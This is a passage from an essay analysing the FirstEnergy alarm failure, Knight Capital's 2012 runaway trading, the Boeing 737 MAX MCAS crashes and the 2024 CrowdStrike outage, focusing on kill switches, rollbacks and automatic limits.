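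GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours (about 340 years) at customers' sites without triggering the bug, and doubted that more testing would have found it. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, but the company said it had never seen them fail this way. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, however, argued that the same kinds of failure keep returning because makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building reliable software.

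Unum may well be right about this bug, but FirstEnergy could have guarded against it without knowing it existed. A separate program could have sent a test alarm every minute and sounded a buzzer if the alarm failed to appear, which would have caught a stall from any cause. Such a program has to run on equipment that does not fail along with the system it monitors. Cloud companies neglected this precaution two decades later, when outages took down their own status pages and tools.

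### Trees, a forgotten setting and the share of blame

Software was not the main cause of the blackout. The three lines that tripped between 15:05 and 15:41 were within their emergency limits, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close beneath them. Investigators found that someone had recently removed a fourteen-year-old tree from the middle of the Star–South Canton route. The company inspected its lines from the air twice a year and cleared trees from them every five years, which was normal for the industry. NERC (2004) simulated more than 800 possible failures on the grid just before the first line tripped, and none pushed a line or voltage past its limits.

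The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional organisation overseeing FirstEnergy's part of the grid, should have provided a second check, but its monitoring also failed. It used a program that estimated the state of the network every five minutes. An engineer switched off the automatic runs to correct an error, then forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch at 13:30. A colleague noticed at 14:40, but the program then failed to produce a usable estimate because nobody had entered the loss of a line in western Ohio. According to the Task Force, MISO could not fully see the danger on FirstEnergy's system until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. MISO learned only that evening, from its logs, that the Harding–Chamberlin line had tripped. FirstEnergy had also not signed the agreement that would have given MISO clear authority over it, although the Task Force thinks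 MISO should have issued orders anyway.

NERC treats the operators' ignorance, the trees and the weak regional monitoring as equally necessary, so removing any one could have broken the chain of events. The evidence is stronger for the trees than for the alarms. With properly cleared routes, those three lines would almost certainly not have failed within 36 minutes on a calm day, even with the computer failures. Working alarms would have given the operators a full hour's warning, but they would still have had to use it well, with little emergency training and few remote switches. Even an operator who met the 30-minute rule could have acted too late to save Hanna–Juniper, which tripped 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin.

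GE sent its correction to more than 100 utilities worldwide. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reported that FirstEnergy had installed GE's fixes and was speeding up its plans to replace the XA/21. Besides software changes, NERC required FirstEnergy to be able, by 30 June 2004, to cut 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of being told to.

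## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of unintended trading

Knight Capital, a brokerage in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes making share trades that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight's staff could change the program's code and disconnect it from the market. They also noticed the problem within minutes, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had gone almost an hour and a half without realising their alarms had failed.

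The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the web engineer John Allspaw warns against treating the order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC wrote it to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, so it leaves out what the engineers saw that morning and why they acted as they did. *The Knight Capital Disaster* fills some of those gaps from insiders' accounts, but it is second- or third-hand and contradicts the SEC on some details.

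### Parent orders and child orders

The program was an order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's trading system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues.

If a customer wants to buy 500 shares, the router might send child orders for 100 shares each to whichever venues have sellers. Whenever a venue reports a completed trade, known as an execution, the router adds the shares to a running count. It stops when the count reaches 500. If the part of the program that sends child orders never receives the count, it keeps buying 100 shares at a time.

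### How a retired feature came back

SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, traders used it to hold an offer open at a fixed price, and the router placed the order again each time it filled until the total reached a set number. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where it could still run.

In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted executed shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg because it no longer used the feature, so the fault went unnoticed for seven years.

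The trigger was the Retail Liquidity Program, a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for orders from small investors. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) explains that the exchange hoped to win back trading from firms such as Knight. The program was due to open on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

Orders inside Knight's system carried flags, which are markers that switch an option on or off. For the exchange's new scheme, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. In the new code, "yes" meant that an order was eligible for the scheme, but a server still running the old code would read it as an instruction to run Power Peg. Knight planned to prevent this by deleting Power Peg in the same update that introduced the new meaning.

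Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

Allspaw asks why the technician was confident that every server had the new code. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says the staff used a script that skipped any server it could not reach and still reported success, and that one server was down for maintenance that day. This account is plausible, but it says Knight had ten of these servers, while the SEC counted eight.

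### 97 e-mails and 212 orders

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for early trading, and one of Knight's internal systems began sending a group of employees e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 e-mails by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they came in.

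Kitchen Soap fairly asks whether e-mails like the 97 unread warnings were common at Knight, and whether they contained enough information for an engineer to act on. Nobody outside the company knows. But if someone had recognised the name of a feature that Knight had dropped nine years earlier, there would still have been time to repair the eighth server before it did any harm.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders for each parent order in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

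The defective Power Peg code processed 212 customer orders, producing more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks for over 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 executions per customer order, and about 1,500 per second. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy in 80 companies (a long position). It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back (a short position). Knight lost money getting out of both. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares from Knight at a discount.

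Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) compares this with the firm's revenue of $289 million for the entire previous quarter. Knight's own shares fell 32% that day and 63% the next. A $400 million rescue kept the firm in business, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO.

### The repair that made it worse

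People inside and outside Knight noticed the trading quickly. Senior staff saw a large position building as the market opened. The head of Nanex, a market data company, said its monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of stocks at 9:30 (quoted in Martens, 2012). The exchange phoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), and Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to work out which of their systems was responsible.

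Knight's monitoring tools were little help. The unwanted shares accumulated in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily put executions it could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Other kinds of position passed through the same account, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had gone through. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

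Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the team first switched off new and experimental trading programs, the obvious suspects. After tracing the trouble to SMARS, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, expecting the previous version to work.

This rollback spread the fault. Orders continued to arrive with the reused flag set to "yes", which now triggered Power Peg on all eight servers. If Knight's system distributed the orders evenly, the rollback increased the share reaching the defective code from about one in eight to all of them.

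Undoing the change was a reasonable thing to try. The staff had installed the new code within the past few days, and the trouble began that morning, when the scheme it served opened. The previous version had run without any such problem. Engineers commonly undo a change when a system fails just after it, and Kitchen Soap asks whether anyone should be surprised that Knight did so.

The staff did not know that the old code was the cause because they did not know that one server had never received the new code. The old version had been safe only because no orders arrived with that flag set. The rollback restored the previous week's program, but orders still arrived with the flag set. To undo the change completely, Knight would also have had to stop setting it. The unread e-mails mentioned Power Peg and might have alerted the staff, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market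 opened.

Knight's experience also complicates the usual advice to act first and diagnose later, because even rolling back means assuming that the latest change caused the problem and that the earlier version is sound. Both assumptions were false at Knight. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists "automated rollback" among the controls for failures like Knight's, but automatically removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers would have done the same damage sooner. Two other controls on the list, checking that every server has the new code and deleting unused code, would each have prevented the incident.

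### How much a $2 million limit would have saved

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position, which adds long and short positions together, but no software enforced it. The SEC's figures are enough to estimate what enforcing it would have changed.

The gross position at the end was $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion). Over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, it grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate the account would have reached its limit in about 0.8 seconds.

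The loss was about 7% of the final position and averaged a little over $10 million per minute of trading.

| Trading stops | Gross position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit, after 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| At 9:35, when the exchange phoned | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

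These estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The position grew at a steady rate.
- All of it went into the 33 Account, which was empty at the start.
- The automatic limit blocked new orders the moment the account reached $2 million.
- The loss was the same share of the position at every size.

The rate was not steady. According to an analysis described by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, total share trading on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The excess peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than usual, and then fell sharply. That pattern fits a slow start followed by a rollback that made things worse, but no public source gives the time of the rollback. If the position at first grew at a twentieth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in about 16 seconds.

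A slow start also means the table probably overstates the loss up to 9:35. Even at a steady rate, about $410 million of the loss would have come after the exchange's call, in the last 40 of the 45 minutes. The assumption about the loss probably overstates it for small positions, which are easier to sell without moving the price.

An automatic limit could have been much higher than $2 million. Knight presumably chose that figure for people to watch, and a firm of its size might not have wanted a router to stop every time one account crossed it. At the average rate, a limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading after about 41 seconds, at a cost of about $7 million.

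The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would have been simpler than one based on a dollar figure. A separate program could have added up the shares in the child orders and blocked any order that took the total above the number in the parent order. It would have caught the fault within the first few orders, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed.

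Knight did check for mistaken orders, but only before they reached the router. One check required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not cover these 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the opening, and it would not have stopped a program that was trading too much at ordinary prices.

### Did Knight have a kill switch?

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives "no kill switch" as one of the reasons for the disaster, and many people asked at the time why there wasn't one. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading firms typically had a simple command to halt everything at once. David Lauer, who had recently worked at a high-speed trading firm, told them, "Even just a minute or two would have been surprising to me."

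Knight could disconnect from the market, but the SEC found that it had no procedure for halting the SMARS router if it malfunctioned. Knight had also given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. By contrast, certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

Sources disagree about who ended the trading. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight shut itself down at 10:15. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot, the exchange called several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". The SEC's order refers only to when Knight "stopped sending the orders".

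Knight has never explained in public why stopping took so long. Disconnecting would have interrupted service to customers who relied on the firm to carry out their orders, and a technician who did so over what turned out to be a minor glitch would have had to answer for it. PMON was running late, so staff may not have known how large the position had become. At 9:35 they may have been weighing a certain and embarrassing interruption against a loss they could not yet see. Written guidance would have helped by settling that choice in advance, for instance with a rule to disconnect if a position keeps growing and nobody can explain it within a minute.

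Before the rollback, taking the eighth server offline would have ended the incident and left the other seven working normally, but the staff needed to know which server was at fault. Disconnecting the whole router would have been cruder but would not have required that knowledge. SMARS alone handled one percent or a little more of American share trading, so the interruption would have been noticeable but not catastrophic.

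### What the market access rule already required

The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, when American share prices briefly fell more than 5% within minutes. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue. They had to meet most of it by July 2011 and the rest by the end of November 2011, eight months before Knight's accident.

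The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed", in particular, to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, and to reject orders that are probably mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

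The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, explained why the financial controls had to be automatic and had to act before an order reached the market. It gave the example of a faulty program placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Some firms had asked to measure their exposure by completed trades instead, but the SEC insisted that they count orders as they went out because exposure could build up so quickly. PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, measured exposure by completed trades, the method the SEC had rejected.

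The SEC's example was about slow detection. Knight detected its problem quickly but was slow to stop it. An automatic limit on outgoing orders deals with both kinds of delay.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had another warning that October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. AECL had responded similarly to the overdose at Hamilton, by repairing the part it suspected.

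Kitchen Soap objects that after an accident anyone can say a control was not "reasonably designed", because a control that failed will always look unreasonable. The objection has some force against the SEC's findings on how Knight installed its code. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that several of those findings resembled the requirements of another regulation, which the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. The objection is much weaker on the missing capital limit, because the rule plainly called for a preset threshold that blocked orders, and Knight had none for the firm as a whole.

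In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it. It also accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Daniel Hawke, who led the unit that investigated Knight, said brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

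By then the industry had begun to use "kill switch" to mean an automatic limit on trading, which many firms seemed to favour. At a hearing in December 2012, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading Venues* (2013), Senator Mike Crapo described kill switches as automated devices that would turn off a firm's trading when its volume passed a preset maximum. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021) reserves the term for the older meaning, an emergency shutdown by typed command or panic button, and treats it as the last resort after automatic checks on parent and child orders at every stage.

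Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person may rely on manual checks. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic.

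## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: a known fault and a cut-out switch that did not save the aircraft

Unlike Knight's staff, who had no procedure for stopping their router, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had two switches within reach that disconnected the faulty software from the tail, and a checklist for using them. Two of the aircraft still crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, after the software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

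The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, never used the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them 38 seconds after the software first pushed the nose down, but the aircraft still crashed. By then Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had known about the fault for four months.

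### What MCAS did

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer. Its angle determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall, and pilots call adjusting it "trimming". When a pilot pulls back on the control column, the elevators, hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge, raise the nose. If the stabilizer is badly out of trim, the pilots have to keep pulling hard just to fly level.

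The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabilizer automatically. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, writes that Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, Boeing intended that pilots would not notice MCAS and left it out of their manuals and training.

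MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A vane on each side of the nose measured it, but MCAS used only one of the two on any flight. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes how, with the autopilot off, the flaps up and a high reading from the vane, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by 0.27 degrees a second for about nine seconds, a total of roughly 2.5 degrees. Pilots could interrupt it with electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go.

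The pilots' switches also moved the stabilizer more slowly than the software did, at about 0.2 degrees a second on the Ethiopian flight. A crew that answered each full 2.5-degree nose-down movement with five seconds of nose-up trim would recover only about one degree, leaving the stabilizer about 1.5 degrees further nose-down each time.

### Two switches and a wheel

The cut-out switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. The pilots could then move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel beside their seats. The wheel had a fold-out handle, and fifteen turns moved the stabilizer by one "unit", or about one degree.

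Cutting the power stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim, the fastest way to undo MCAS's changes. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches disabled only the automatic commands, but on the MAX either switch disabled the pilots' electric trim as well, the Seattle Times reported in 2019.

The trim wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up, because the air presses harder on the stabilizer. Pulling on the column to hold the nose up adds to the load. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* describes the "roller coaster" technique, a remedy in Boeing's 1982 procedures for the 737-200. The pilots stop pulling and let the nose drop, turn the wheel while the load is lighter, then pull up and repeat. This uses up height that a crew may not have just after takeoff.

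### Lion Air: one crew stopped it and the next did not

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left vane on a Lion Air MAX after several days of faulty speed and altitude readings. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes what followed.

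On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, came on at take-off and did not stop. Aviation Safety Network reports that the crew used the cut-out switches after three automatic nose-down movements. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the captain later turned the power back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for good. The crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way and landed safely. They had help from a third qualified pilot, whose presence in the cockpit KNKT later confirmed.

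BusinessLIVE's *Doomed Lion Air jet was not airworthy on penultimate flight, says report* (2018) reports that the investigators thought the crew should have discontinued the flight. The crew's written report afterwards had worse consequences, because it listed some of the malfunctions but omitted the stick shaker and their use of the cut-out switches. In a statement carried by aviationnews.eu, Boeing drew attention to the missing information about the checklist. But Boeing had also made the fault harder to report. The MAX was supposed to display an alert when its two vanes disagreed, but the alert did not work on this aircraft. Boeing had known since 2017 that a software error disabled the alert on most of the fleet, and had postponed the fix to a later update.

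According to KNKT, only the maintenance procedure for disagreeing vanes would have fixed the problem. The mechanics in Jakarta had no report that would have led them to that procedure, and they cleared the aircraft to fly the next morning. The switch had saved one flight, but the fault remained, and the next crew did not know that the previous crew had needed the switch.

Flight 610 took off just before 6:21 a.m. with the stick shaker already active and the two pilots' instruments showing different speeds. At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about ten seconds. The captain called for some flap again and trimmed back to 4.7, but the aircraft lost about 600 feet.

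MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so it stopped when the crew extended them. The crew had no way of knowing this. When they later retracted the flaps, MCAS started pushing the nose down again. The captain countered each push for most of the flight, and Fortune (2018) reports that the pilots kept control for about ten minutes. Near the end he handed over to the first officer, who trimmed the nose back up less, and the aircraft dived, killing all 189 people on board.

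The pilots had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds. They did not recognise a "runaway stabilizer", the failure whose checklist would have led them to the cut-out switches. KNKT blames the number of alerts, the repeated nose-down commands and the frequent radio calls.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The Ethiopian captain was 29 and had flown 8,122 hours, while the first officer was 25 and had flown 361. Unlike the Lion Air crew, they apparently knew that MCAS existed.

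Seconds after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane's stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker came on, and his instruments began to understate speed and altitude. He engaged the autopilot on the third attempt and ordered the flaps up. The autopilot disconnected itself after 32 seconds, and MCAS started four seconds later.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer, in units |
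|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS pushes again until the captain interrupts it | 2.3 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims up for nine seconds | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew cut the power to the motor | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third push, and nothing moves | 2.3 |
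| 05:41:51 | The first officer tries the wheel for five seconds | No correction |
| About 05:43:10 | The crew restore the power and trim up in two brief pulses | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS pushes for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stop | |

The first officer suggested using the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed at once. The switches worked as Boeing had designed them, but they left the stabilizer about 2.5 units too far nose-down for the aircraft's speed. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. The aircraft still climbed from 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200.

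When the first officer tried the trim wheel, he said, "It is not working". Boeing calculated that turning it needed between 42 and 53 pounds of force, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020). Restoring the trim would have taken about 40 turns. The investigators tried a similar wheel on a Boeing test rig at a simulated 340 knots. The rig could simulate a trim error of only 1.5 units, and even then they needed two hands to turn the wheel.

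After the captain said their pull was "not enough", the crew restored power to the electric trim. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* notes that Boeing's instructions were to leave it off. The crew needed electric trim, but restoring it also reconnected MCAS. After MCAS's fourth push, the aircraft dived, reaching about 500 knots with its nose more than 40 degrees down. The final report gives the pilots' last pull as up to 110 pounds in its summary and up to 180 in its detailed history. All 157 people on board died.

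Even then, the crew might in principle have saved the aircraft by restoring the power, holding the trim switch for about twelve seconds and cutting the power again. Nine seconds of electric trim had recovered 1.9 units on the earlier attempt, so another 2.5 would have taken about twelve seconds, although the motor might have worked more slowly at that speed. MCAS could not push the nose down while a pilot was trimming, or for five seconds afterwards. The crew trimmed only briefly. To do more, they would have had to work out MCAS's timing while pulling hard on the column.

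The cut-out stopped the software on both flights where pilots used it. The Lion Air crew could still turn the wheel afterward, but the state of the Ethiopian aircraft prevented its crew from doing so. Knight had faced a milder version of the problem, since stopping its orders left it with billions of dollars in unwanted shares, which it could sell at a loss over the following days. A kill switch for a physical system may therefore need a second device that can return the system to a safe state after the software stops. The wheel was that device on the MAX, but it was least effective when the pilots most needed it.

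### The 132 days between the crashes

This fault was much easier to diagnose than those in the Therac-25 or FirstEnergy's alarms, because it did not depend on timing and anyone with the right simulator could reproduce it by feeding MCAS a false reading. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that one false vane reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and "possible impact with terrain". Boeing then sent airlines a message that named MCAS, which is how most pilots first heard of it.

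The FAA's directive told crews to control the aircraft with the column and electric trim, cut power to the trim motor if the stabilizer kept moving, and leave it off for the rest of the flight. A note said they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting the power. This step was vital for the Ethiopian crew, who began it but cut the power with less than half the correction made. The directive left the dangerous software unchanged and relied on each crew to respond correctly, whereas AECL's instruction to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key had at least made the dangerous action harder.

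Boeing began changing the software after the first crash and submitted the new version to the FAA for certification on 21 January 2019. When the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, the FAA expected to require the change by April. Locating the fault had taken days, but designing, testing and certifying a repair was taking months, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX in the meantime.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The US House transportation committee made the analysis public a year later. At that average rate, the chance of at least one more crash in the 132 days after the first works out at between 11% and 17%. The FAA's method would have given a lower figure because the fleet was still small that winter.

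The FAA's estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would cope with the failure. At the time, two crews had faced it and one had lost the aircraft. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and neither crew had seen the new instructions, but these cases gave little reason to expect 99% success. The third crew to face the failure had the instructions and still crashed.

Grounding the fleet was the only way to stop the faulty software without relying on pilots. It would have been very expensive, and the FAA could reasonably have expected its warning to reduce the danger. Still, the FAA had a calculation showing that the fault was unacceptable in the long run, and it treated the warning as sufficient in the short run. China grounded its MAX aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

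The FAA did not lift the grounding until November 2020, partly because testing had uncovered another fault in the flight computers. The aircraft had always had two vanes, and the new MCAS compares them and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome that push with the column. The vanes had differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison alone would have prevented the first push on both flights.

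### Pilots or design?

Hardly anyone disputes that MCAS responded to false readings. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged it in a message quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, although he described the accidents as the result of "a chain of events". People disagree about how much of the rest of that chain was the crews' fault.

The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down movements as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Their leader, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to "disclose early and attentively" the problems with MCAS, as Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) reports. In its own report in September 2020, the House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and weak supervision by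 the FAA. It found that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would recognise and deal with the failure in seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board and its French counterpart, the BEA, took part in the Ethiopian inquiry, and both objected to its final report. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* describes the BEA's complaint that the report neglected the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS started. The pilots left the engines near take-off power throughout, and the resulting speed made the aircraft much harder to control. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says some participants thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design.

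These critics have a good case that the crew made the situation worse. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was warning of a stall. He then had the flaps retracted, which allowed MCAS to start. But the false readings help explain why the engine power stayed high. The captain's altitude reading was too low, so the automatic throttle did not reduce power at the usual height. The pilots could have reduced it by hand, but the captain's display also understated their speed.

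It is much less clear that flying slower would have freed the wheel. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau had pilots try to turn it in a training simulator with the stabilizer at 2.5 units, close to its position on the accident flight. At 250 and 300 knots they could not move it. At 220 they could barely move it and did not complete one turn. In another session a pilot set the stabilizer at 2.3 units, left the electric power off and adjusted the engines by hand, but still could not bring the aircraft back to land. These few trials in the airline's own simulator are not conclusive, but they suggest that reducing speed would probably not have been enough once the crew had cut the electric power at 2.3 units.

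Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors and treats Boeing's design as the start of a sequence that also required the others. A better maintenance report on 28 October, or the crew's use of the cut-out switches the next morning, might have prevented the crash, but neither would have changed the software on the other MAX aircraft.

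## CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Amazon, 2024–2025: quick diagnosis and slow recovery

The Ethiopian pilots disconnected MCAS within 38 seconds but could not undo its effect on the stabilizer. Three large computer outages in 2024 and 2025 followed a similar course. Each time, the company's engineers found the cause within 78 minutes and dealt with it within three hours. Recovery took much longer, for a different reason in each case.

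| Time from the start | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Amazon, 19–20 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source identified | Within 78 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Fault withdrawn, switched off or repaired | 78 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Service largely restored | Almost 6 days | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| What delayed recovery | Crashed machines could not receive the fix | Restarting servers overloaded a database | Dependent systems collapsed under a backlog |

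### CrowdStrike's missing 21st value

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of an attack. Customers install a program called a sensor on each machine. Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates every day.

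In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a type of rule to catch attackers who misuse "named pipes", which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definitions file listed 21 values that these rules could test, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because the four rules CrowdStrike released in March and April all had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never read the value. CrowdStrike's automated tests used wildcards there too. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that position. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list of 20, and crashed the machine.

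CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checked rules before release, passed the new rule because, like the definitions file, it was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company had relied on the validator, a stress test in March and the success of the earlier rules. Running the rule in a real sensor would have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release.

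### Why one bad read stopped the whole machine

If an ordinary program reads memory it should not, Windows closes the program and the user can reopen it. Falcon ran partly in the kernel, the part of the operating system that manages memory and hardware for every other program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart in the same way. After such a fault, Windows's own memory may be corrupted, so it halts the whole machine to avoid damaging data.

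Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed CrowdStrike's diagnosis. The reports also show that, just before the instruction that failed, Falcon checked that the address it was about to read was not zero. The address passed this check but did not point to valid memory.

Security companies have good reasons to accept this risk. A program in the kernel can observe the whole machine, start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs, and resist attempts to disable it, even by an intruder with administrator privileges. But starting early also made the CrowdStrike fault harder to repair. When a crashed machine restarted, Falcon loaded the bad file again and could crash the machine before anyone was able to use it.

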